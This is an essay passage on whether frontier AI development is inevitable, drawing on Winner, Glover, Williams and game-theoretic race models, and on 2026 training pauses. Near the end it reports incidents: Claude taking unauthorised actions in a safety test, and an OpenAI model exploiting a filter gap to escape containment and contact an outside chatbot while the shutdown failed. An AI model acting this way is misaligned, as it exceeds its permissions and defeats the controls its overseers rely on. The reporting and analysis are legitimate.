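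Melman's worry about helplessness is harder to dismiss. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Winner's account allows for this, since half of it is the disposition to let things continue. But a reader who remembers only the title of his book could easily become more disposed to do so.

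A related objection is that companies, not technologies, are in charge. Balabanian raises it, although he cites Winner with approval. He blames General Motors for the smog in Los Angeles, while some defenders of technology blamed the people who chose to drive. By his account, General Motors bought the area's electric railway, which had run services over 1,200 miles of line in the 1920s, and destroyed it to sell more cars.

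Winner answered a Marxist version of this objection by arguing that whoever is in power, capitalist or socialist, has to take roughly the same steps to keep a country's technology running and growing. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* identifies the underlying question as "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?"

Balabanian and Winner can both be right about Los Angeles. If a company destroyed the railway, somebody made the choice Balabanian describes and was responsible for it. Winner explains why that choice was so hard to undo. Once the city had spread out along its roads, any later mayor, whatever their politics, had to keep them open.

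The philosopher Andrew Feenberg raises a different difficulty. His *Questioning Technology* lists the belief that society must adapt to technical "imperatives" as one of the main claims of determinism. Railways need timetables, for instance, so people who had told the time by church bells and the sun had to buy watches. Winner's version is milder than full determinism because it begins with a choice. But Feenberg argues in *Transforming Technology* that several technologies and paths of progress are possible, and that choosing among them is political. If so, people who dislike what one technology requires may be able to get what they want from another.

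Winner agreed with much of this. He wrote that different ideas of political life call for different technologies, and that the possibilities seemed almost endless. But he had little hope of improving an existing technology by regulating it better, because the fact that people use it at all "far outweighs" how they use it.

One could also object that the five patterns fit any large organisation. A charity that has helped to cure a disease may look for another disease, and a church may try to influence the law. Winner counted organisations as a kind of technology, so he could accept these cases, but then we learn less about machines from his theory. His better reply is that people depend on some systems far more than on others. Donors to a charity that closes can give to another one, but if an electricity company says that it must expand or the lights will go out, the whole country has to take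 it seriously.

This reply works better for electricity than for some of Winner's own examples. Homes would still have had power if NASA had closed or the air force had gone without a new bomber. In those cases, ambitious managers with allies in Congress seem to explain about as much as the technology does.

### Applied to the AI companies

Winner was not writing about AI companies, so applying his theory to the inevitability claim requires interpretation. The theory can fairly be read as supporting one part of the developers' case and weakening another.

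Winner's account supports AI developers' claim that they can't simply stop. OpenAI said that its nonprofit structure had to change to attract enough capital, and Anthropic says that commercial success is central to its mission. Both statements follow Winner's formula. A company that has chosen to influence AI by training frontier models must raise money, sell products and find electricity. Its customers, employees and investors then rely on it to continue. Developers who mention these commitments may be describing a real constraint, even if it is also convenient for them.

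But Winner's imperative gives them no reason to think they had to make the commitments in the first place. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, OpenAI had no data centres to fill and no investors to repay. Google's work may have put pressure on the two men, but pressure from a rival is different from the kind Winner describes.

His formula also separates running an AI model from building a more capable one. A company that sells access to a model needs chips, power and engineers to keep it working, but it doesn't need to build the next model to do so. The next model becomes a requirement only if something else depends on it, such as a loan that the company can repay only from the profits of a better product. That pressure is real, but it comes partly from how much the company chose to borrow.

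The requirements also depend on the goal. If a company wants to give doctors a useful assistant, the requirements may be many, but they are finite. If a company or a country wants to stay ahead of every rival, they never end, because each advance by a rival adds a new one. People who make the ceding-ground claim have usually chosen the goal of staying ahead, and they may then feel that the technology is forcing them to do what that goal requires.

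Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause may be a case of reverse adaptation. Its founders wanted someone to develop AI carefully, and they chose a frontier company as the means. The promise could have stopped that company in the middle of a race, so a follower of Winner would say that Anthropic reduced its goal to fit the means. Anthropic itself pointed to less careful rivals. One way to test the two explanations would be to see whether Anthropic also held back if those rivals slowed down while its bills stayed the same. Anthropic has said it would, but so far nobody has been able to check.

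The pattern of finding a threat fits some of the talk about China. OpenAI, for example, regularly cites China to support the policies it wants. The perfect circle partly fits too, since Washington's chip controls gave Beijing a reason to spend more on chips, and American companies could then point to that spending. This can happen without anyone lying, because China does want to lead the world in AI, just as the Soviet Union did have missiles.

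The developers' statements since the summer of 2026 fit Winner's pattern less well. In that pattern, people discover a crisis that calls for more of what they already do, but Amodei and Altman have described a danger in their own products that calls for building them more slowly. The older threat still matters, though, because Amodei would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows.

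Amodei's change of mind about a substantial slowdown also bears on Winner's two ingredients. When he asked for one in September, the companies were no less committed to their chips and data centres, but the dangers had become more obvious and people were willing to discuss an idea that had sounded hopeless a few months earlier. So at least some of the apparent impossibility in January came from people's disposition to let the process continue. The process itself remains, and even developers who agree to slow down together will have bills to pay.

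Winner would probably have doubted the developers' belief that they can make AI much safer by building it carefully. If using a technology matters far more than how people use it, and anyone in charge has to take roughly the same steps, then a careful company with data centres to pay for will end up behaving much like a careless one. This would weaken the ceding-ground claim, because it would matter less which company was ahead. But he seems to go too far, since a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon is safer than one that helps, even if the companies that built them have the same costs.

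Winner's own remedy was an experiment he called epistemological Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines. Winner proposed instead that people agree to disconnect a technology for a while, see what they really depend on, and then decide whether to reconnect it. He expected some chaos and confusion at first. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, responding to a lecture Winner gave after winning the Bernal Prize in 2020, traces the idea to twentieth-century political and artistic modernism.

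An AI company could try this on a small scale by running its current models for six months without training anything more capable. If it could still pay its lenders and keep its customers, its existing commitments hadn't required the next model. If it kept its customers but ran out of money, its own financial commitments were the problem. If customers left for a rival's newer model, the pressure came from competition.

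## Whether one developer's abstention changes anything

A company that stopped training new models for six months would lose money and probably customers. If the replaceability claim is true, the pause would make nobody safer, because rivals would build the same models at about the same time. If the ceding-ground claim is true, the pause would make everyone less safe, because less careful rivals would take the lead.

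### The chemical weapons job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his cases, a scientist who wishes nobody worked on chemical weapons might still take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, because someone else will if she doesn't. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, Glover defended the consequentialist view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. On that view, taking the job isn't wrong if it makes no difference.

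Glover thought people often believe wrongly that their actions make no difference. Sometimes the cause is what he called a size illusion. A donor notices that her gift won't end a famine and concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it might save somebody's life. An AI researcher who says "my leaving won't stop AI" may be making the same mistake, because even a delay can be worth having.

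Glover also imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes a plate, each has robbed somebody of a lunch. If instead every bandit takes one bean from each plate, each can say that he hasn't harmed anyone, because nobody would notice a single missing bean, but the villagers still have nothing to eat. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which is one lunch, even when that share is spread across a hundred people. By the same reasoning, if a dozen developers each bring dangerous AI forward by a few weeks, none of them can dismiss its contribution as negligible.

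Other outcomes depend on a sharp threshold. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing. The model of ten developers, each of which builds AI only if at least three others do, also has a threshold. If one developer stops, the other nine keep building, but if eight stop together, the last two stop as well. On Glover's view, the first company achieves nothing by stopping unless its example makes others more likely to stop. He called such effects spirals. A political party that loses a few voters looks less worth voting for and so loses more, so a vote for a losing candidate can matter by helping to keep the party alive.

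Some philosophers deny that consequences settle the question. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and can have a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. This is the ceding-ground claim applied to one employee, and if only the results count, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to add up, when they are what make his actions his own.

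Someone who founds an AI company because worse people would otherwise lead the field has a weaker case than George. George slows the research by taking a job that would otherwise go to a more zealous chemist. A new AI company usually adds a competitor without displacing any of its rivals.

Another objection to Glover is that it can be unfair not to do one's share even when doing it would change nothing. He distinguished between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who doesn't vote, which doesn't add to other voters' burden. A developer that races while its rivals hold back is more like the person who stops pushing, because it can take the customers they give up.

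Glover was less impressed by the question "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how we describe "it". An AI company can say that if everyone did what it does, everyone would build AI carefully, while its critics can say that dozens of companies would be racing.

He also saw a danger in his own view, because people who believed that they could do terrible things whenever it made no difference would persuade themselves that it made no difference. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, seemed to suspect himself of this in May 2023, when he had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

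The excuse that somebody else would have done it is weaker for Hinton than for a developer in 2026. He worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. Clancy's estimates suggest that it can take twenty years for somebody else to publish a neglected idea, but usually takes less for a popular one. Hinton also taught Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. Without Hinton, somebody else would probably have made neural networks work eventually, but it could have taken much longer, and different people might have founded the AI companies.

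### How close the followers are

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also Chinese, so they must be at least as far behind. Amodei gave these figures to show how much a six-week delay would set Anthropic back, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small.

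The gap between the leader and the second company limits how long one company's exit can directly delay a capability. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability on 1 January and the second company on 1 April. If the leader leaves, the capability arrives on 1 April, three months later. If the leader only pauses for six weeks, it still gets there first, in mid-February. If the second company leaves instead, the capability still arrives on 1 January.

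Three months is only an estimate, because the follower's schedule may change. It could arrive before April by hiring the leader's researchers, buying its chips and winning its customers. Or it might take longer, if it had been relying on the leader to show which methods work. This second possibility matters most if the American developers quit together, because a Chinese developer that is nine months behind while it can learn from American models might need more than nine months to reach the same point alone.

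A three-month delay may matter even though it is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 8%, and a shorter delay would help in proportion. Three months would then cut the chance by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives in expectation. These numbers are invented, but a developer who believes the risks are anywhere near this large can't call a short delay meaningless.

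The same arithmetic counts against leaving if the new leader is less careful. If having it in front raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, leaving would save an expected 40 million lives but lose an expected 80 million. The direct effect of leaving therefore depends on both the gap between the two companies and how they differ in care.

Anthropic relied on this second effect when it argued in 2026 against pausing alone. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Lawfare agrees that a single company would accomplish little by pausing, but thinks a joint pause by frontier developers may be the responsible choice.

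*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post, calls the argument "fundamentally wrong" because it ignores many of the actual or possible effects of a pause. A change of front-runner is only the most direct effect. If the leading company stopped and explained that it couldn't make its next model safe, legislators might take the danger more seriously, and researchers at other companies might ask their employers why they were continuing. These effects are uncertain, but Anthropic can't easily dismiss them, because its own "race to the top" depends on one company's example changing what the others do.

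### What a careful entrant does to its rivals

Indirect effects can be larger than the gap because they change how fast everyone else works. Suppose the other developers would need another 60 months to build very capable AI. A new company publishes useful methods, attracts investors to the field and makes its rivals hurry, so that all of them work 10% faster. They now finish more than five months sooner, even if the new company never takes the lead. Closing the company later wouldn't undo most of this, because the methods would still be public and rivals would keep the investors and the habit of hurrying. A founder deciding whether to start a company may therefore have much more influence than a chief executive deciding whether to shut one down.

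The indirect effects can also be good. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders believed they could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. To do that, a company has to do more than build safer models than its rivals.

Suppose the existing developers' systems carry a 10% risk of serious harm. A careful company enters with systems that carry a 5% risk and takes 30% of the market. If nothing else changes, its entry lowers the average risk, weighted by market share, from 10% to 8.5% (70% of 10 plus 30% of 5).

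But its rivals may respond to the competition by testing less and releasing their models sooner. If their risk rises from 10% to more than about 12.1%, the average exceeds 10% and the careful company has made things worse, even though its own risk is half what theirs was.

If the company is smaller, a smaller rise in its rivals' risk is enough to make its entry harmful. With only 10% of the market, it does harm once their risk passes about 10.6%. The company may also become less careful under pressure. If it has 30% of the market and its own risk is 8% instead of 5%, it does harm once its rivals' risk passes about 10.9%. But the benefit can grow if its example makes its rivals safer. If their risk falls to 9%, a company with 30% of the market and a 5% risk brings the average down to 7.8%.

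An average is a reasonable measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It is misleading if one system alone could cause a catastrophe, because a dangerous model doesn't become harmless when half its users switch to another company. Suppose one existing developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the entrant adds an independent 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 14.5%, so the entrant has increased the danger without making its rival any more reckless. To bring the total back to 10%, the entrant would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 5.3%, through its example or, as Amodei hopes, by building AI that helps defend against dangerous AI.

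Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies. Anthropic can cite the safety frameworks its rivals published after its own, and its critics the speed of the race, but neither provides a percentage. The example does show why being more careful than the others is not enough to justify taking part, since a company also needs to know how its participation has changed them.

### Companies that held back alone

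Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it. It later explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had prioritized using the model for safety research and was wary of speeding up AI progress by demonstrating frontier capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed.

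Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot is fairly good evidence for the replaceability claim. It delayed the public arrival of chatbots like it by perhaps half a year, and OpenAI got the fame and the customers. But the decision also postponed the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, and few single decisions could have delayed it even that long. Anthropic had more influence over the timing before the rush began than afterwards.

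In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors might not pause too. In a July statement on pacing, employees of several companies similarly acknowledged, according to Axios, that no single developer could risk slowing down unilaterally because of "intense competitive pressure". Within about a month, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down unilaterally.

OpenAI was the first to make its pause public. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to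 frontier research". Its new monitoring systems also used about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored, and that use continues after a pause ends. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

The pause was narrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* says that most research and deployment continued, along with product work. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". That is plausible, but any damage was hard to see a few weeks later. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, and Siddiqui (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the model was straining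 the company's computing capacity. OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

A pause may also help a company compete by keeping researchers who would otherwise leave. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argues that without a pause, OpenAI would have lost even more researchers. It had recently lost several senior safety and ethics staff, including its head of safety systems.

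Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August it revealed that it had paused some training. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out the contrast with Anthropic's earlier statement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

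Only 13 days separated the two announcements, and Anthropic's pause of several weeks had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own, so the dates don't fit very well with Anthropic following OpenAI's example. Anthropic may have copied the decision to tell the public rather than the decision to pause. Both companies had also just had alarming incidents, and both had endorsed the July statement. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who suggested that the statement deserved the credit.

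The episode counts against the ceding-ground claim, whichever company moved first. Anthropic has usually presented itself as the more careful of the two, yet in mid-August OpenAI told the public that it had slowed down, while Anthropic said that it didn't need to. If outsiders can't tell which company is more careful in a given month, it is hard to be confident that the world is worse off when one falls behind the other. The claim is more convincing when the rival has no safeguards at all.

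On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it could test its repairs. It also decided to abandon the escaped model and train a new one.

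OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In November, while arguing for shared rules, the company said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The cost is easy to believe, since expensive chips and researchers had less to do. But 11 days is short compared with a gap of a few months, and OpenAI was using the cost as evidence that careful companies need protection from less careful ones.

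Rivals had little opportunity to respond. News of the pause came out only in the last week of September, a few days before the pause ended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption more than three weeks after it happened. A competitor that wanted to pause for exactly as long as OpenAI couldn't have relied on the news to know when to resume.

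OpenAI's pauses are also an imperfect test of whether a company will hold back for everyone's benefit. A company whose models are breaking into other firms' computers has selfish reasons to stop and fix them, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment.

Anthropic's next delay is a clearer case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using any new model to improve future ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, or put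 Anthropic six weeks behind if it had no lead.

Anthropic could take these steps without thinking that a lone pause would transform the industry. But the steps are hard to reconcile with the view that a company can't hold back unless its competitors do. It would be more accurate to say that a company can hold back for weeks, but perhaps not for years. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down by roughly similar amounts during 2026, without any agreement, so neither gave the other a decisive advantage.

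Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but told Nolan that the field needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, not ad hoc ones. He also thought the companies still hadn't used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. A pause doesn't improve safety if the company spends it waiting for its competitors to catch up.

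Some evidence suggests that one company's step can spread to others. In September Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the access an employee has, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, then advocated similar steps across the industry. The government might have asked for this anyway. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than falling behind. The 2022 case is the only one of these in which a company clearly held back for longer than its lead lasted, and it lost the lead.

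## Whether rivals are forced to race

Anthropic lost its lead in 2022 because OpenAI released a chatbot while Anthropic was holding its own back. People who make the inevitability claim often assume that rivals have to behave like this because, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the others do. But rivals who think racing is dangerous enough are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, even if nothing else about them has changed.

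### When racing stops paying

Suppose two countries can either race to build very capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a score of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. Racing is better whatever the other country does, because a country that races gets 10 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the other races. So both countries race and get 4, although both could have had 6 by holding back.

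Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a chance p of a disaster that gives both countries −20 in place of their usual scores. A lone racer's expected score is then 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, which is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint once p passes 4/30, or about 13%. Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A country should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still race against a rival that races, because it faces the danger either way and might as well compete.

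Racing may also be more dangerous with two countries than with one, because each would fall behind if it stopped to test its systems. Suppose the risk is 20% when one country races, which gives the country that stays out an expected payoff of −4. If a second racer raises the risk above one third, the expected payoff from joining falls below −4, and staying out is best whatever the rival does.

| What a country and its rival do | No risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 20% alone, 40% together |
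|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Both race | 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

With no risk or a 10% risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk they are in an assurance game, and in the last column neither has any reason to race.

Nobody knows the risk, p, so governments have to act on their own estimates. If America thinks the risk is 5% and China thinks it is 20%, America races whatever China does, and China, expecting this, races too. One optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

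Even governments that agree about the risk need to trust each other to avoid a race, though they need less trust the more dangerous they think it would be. If both put the risk at 15%, each should hold back only if it is at least 87% sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 62% if they put the risk at 20%, and to 36% if they put it at 30%.

### Which numbers are in dispute

In the example, a risk above 13% turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk from racing to superintelligence at 15%, just above that threshold. It cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But it adds that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, which would leave the dilemma in place.

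These surveys also covered the risk from AI in general, whereas the game depends on the extra risk from racing. If AI were just as dangerous when built slowly, holding back would only postpone the disaster. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. If he is right, and racing stops them from making those choices, racing could account for most of the danger.

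People also disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. If a disaster scored −90 instead of −20, a 4% risk would be enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. If it were no worse than coming second, the risk would have to reach 40%. The physicist Arthur Compton, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the Earth's atmosphere and ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view.

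A government that agreed with the slogan might score defeat at −20 as well. With a 20% risk, it would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 62%, before doing so itself. An extreme fear of defeat therefore means restraint requires much more trust, but it doesn't by itself bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

The prize for winning is just as uncertain. A lone racer gets 10 only if its advantage is large and lasting. If the other country soon catches up and the lone racer gets only 7, a risk of 4% is enough to make mutual restraint better. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". A country that slows down a little doesn't lose much if its rival cheats, though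 a small slowdown also removes less of the danger.

Companies may face different incentives from countries. If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in its developer, whereas investors lose money if the developer slows down and loses customers. ABC News reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond this year while it worked on safety. Two companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries were in an assurance game. Their governments could change that, for instance by making developers pay for the damage their models help cause.

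### How competition wears down safety

The countries in the example can choose not to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that everybody races and asks how careful the winner would be.

In their model, each team's skill is a matter of luck, but the team chooses its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing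 only its own level of safety.

Skill ranges from 0 to a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the less a team can gain by cutting corners. Suppose the maximum is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Two teams will then both choose complete safety, but four teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster will be 50%.

The extra teams matter because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins. One of two equal teams wins half the time, and one of four wins a quarter of the time, so the expected harm to a team from its own carelessness falls by half. But a small cut in safety still adds as much to a team's chance of winning as it would with two teams. If the four teams had half as much enmity, they would return to complete safety.

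More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when more is known about the teams' skill. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When each team knows both skill levels, the leader can see when its rival is close, and then has to drop some of its own precautions to stay ahead.

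Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. And if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own.

The AI companies of 2026 are close to the model's case in which every developer knows how capable its rivals are. They sell systems that their rivals can test, and the leaders are only a few months apart. Outside inspection could still be useful, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is about how capable a rival is, while players in an assurance game need to know whether a rival is holding back. An inspector could in principle report whether a company is holding back without revealing much about its capabilities.

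The model can't show whether anyone has to race, since its teams have no option to stop. It also never treats a disaster as worse than defeat, even at full enmity. Roussel and colleagues changed both assumptions. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which can be many times worse than a win is good.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that someone can build superintelligence. Under the model's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures they are in an assurance game, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If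 the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so states that expect to share in a rival's success find it easier to hold back.

They also found a case, not in the payoff example, where one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused or both raced, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

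This result is a problem for people who want America to restrict China's access to chips and slow down at the same time. The restrictions would widen the gap, making America more willing to pause but China less willing to follow. The model is simple, though. Each state chooses only once, and Roussel and colleagues admit that real governments also have to think about the next election.

### Whether the race is worth winning

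Americans who want to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but conclude that if they are true, a race would be disastrous.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would treat an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres before it was finished. If they left the project alone because they thought they could win the race, America couldn't be sure of winning it. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if people lost control of it. Even if people kept control, the few in charge would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, and America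 could lose the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 2 and its rival 0. With those scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so they think even imperfect monitoring could be enough. But the scores depend on their view of the dangers. A government that valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2 would face a prisoner's dilemma.

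They also describe a situation in which racing makes sense. America thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it thinks would be just as bad. A government that wanted only to survive would build it. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government wouldn't build it, so the example supports racing only if cooperation can't achieve much.

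One of their reasons for optimism now looks weaker. In 2024 they expected that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, so countries could give up superintelligence and keep the civilian uses. By 2026, AI companies were using the same models to write software for customers and to speed up AI research. A government that wants only the ordinary economic benefits of AI may therefore also fund progress towards superintelligence.

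Grace (2026) makes a shorter argument about the word "race" itself in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published by the research group AI Impacts. Grace imagines champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they aren't in a chess tournament, and they are making a mistake if they want a prize. Similarly, companies and governments may be going as fast as they can, but that doesn't prove that speed is good for them.

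She also compares them to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The neighbours' hurry isn't a good enough reason for a city to pull in the biggest horse available.

The payoff example supports Grace, because two countries can race in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the rivals' interest.

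Her argument doesn't show that AI would harm whoever builds it, and developers who think they can build it safely expect to benefit. Even if China were wrong to believe that it had to reach superintelligence first, America would still have to deal with a China that was racing. But mistaken beliefs are easier to change than real conflicts of interest, and an incident like the attack on Hugging Face may change them faster than any argument.

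### What Washington and Beijing want

America's and China's intentions matter most. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would continue to. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that by late September he had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Together, the beliefs that the prize is very large and the risk very small produce a prisoner's dilemma. If Trump meant what he said, America would race even if it were sure that China would hold back.

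His government's policy doesn't entirely fit those words, because it has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to its rival in the race. Not all Americans share the president's view. In September, Musk joined Altman and Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow down. The three run some of the companies the US would rely on to win, and they apparently thought the risk was much higher than Trump did.

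Roussel and colleagues think the world is coming to see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous, which would make a moratorium more stable. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and some of it didn't last. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme targeted staff still on probation, who included most federal employees working on AI. A government's estimate of the risk can rise after a disaster, but it can evidently also fall after an election.

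The Chinese government has been more cautious in public. Naharnet described Xi Jinping's tone at the September summit as more measured than Trump's, and reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control. This commits China to very little, since nobody proposes to develop AI outside human control. But Xi did accept that losing control is possible, which Trump did not do in his dismissals.

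China is spending heavily on AI, but the amount doesn't show what it is aiming for. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The chip fund that the state set up in 2024 is nearly as large. But the two leading American companies alone are spending hundreds of billions. China could be spending less because it isn't trying to win, or because it can't buy enough advanced chips to spend more.

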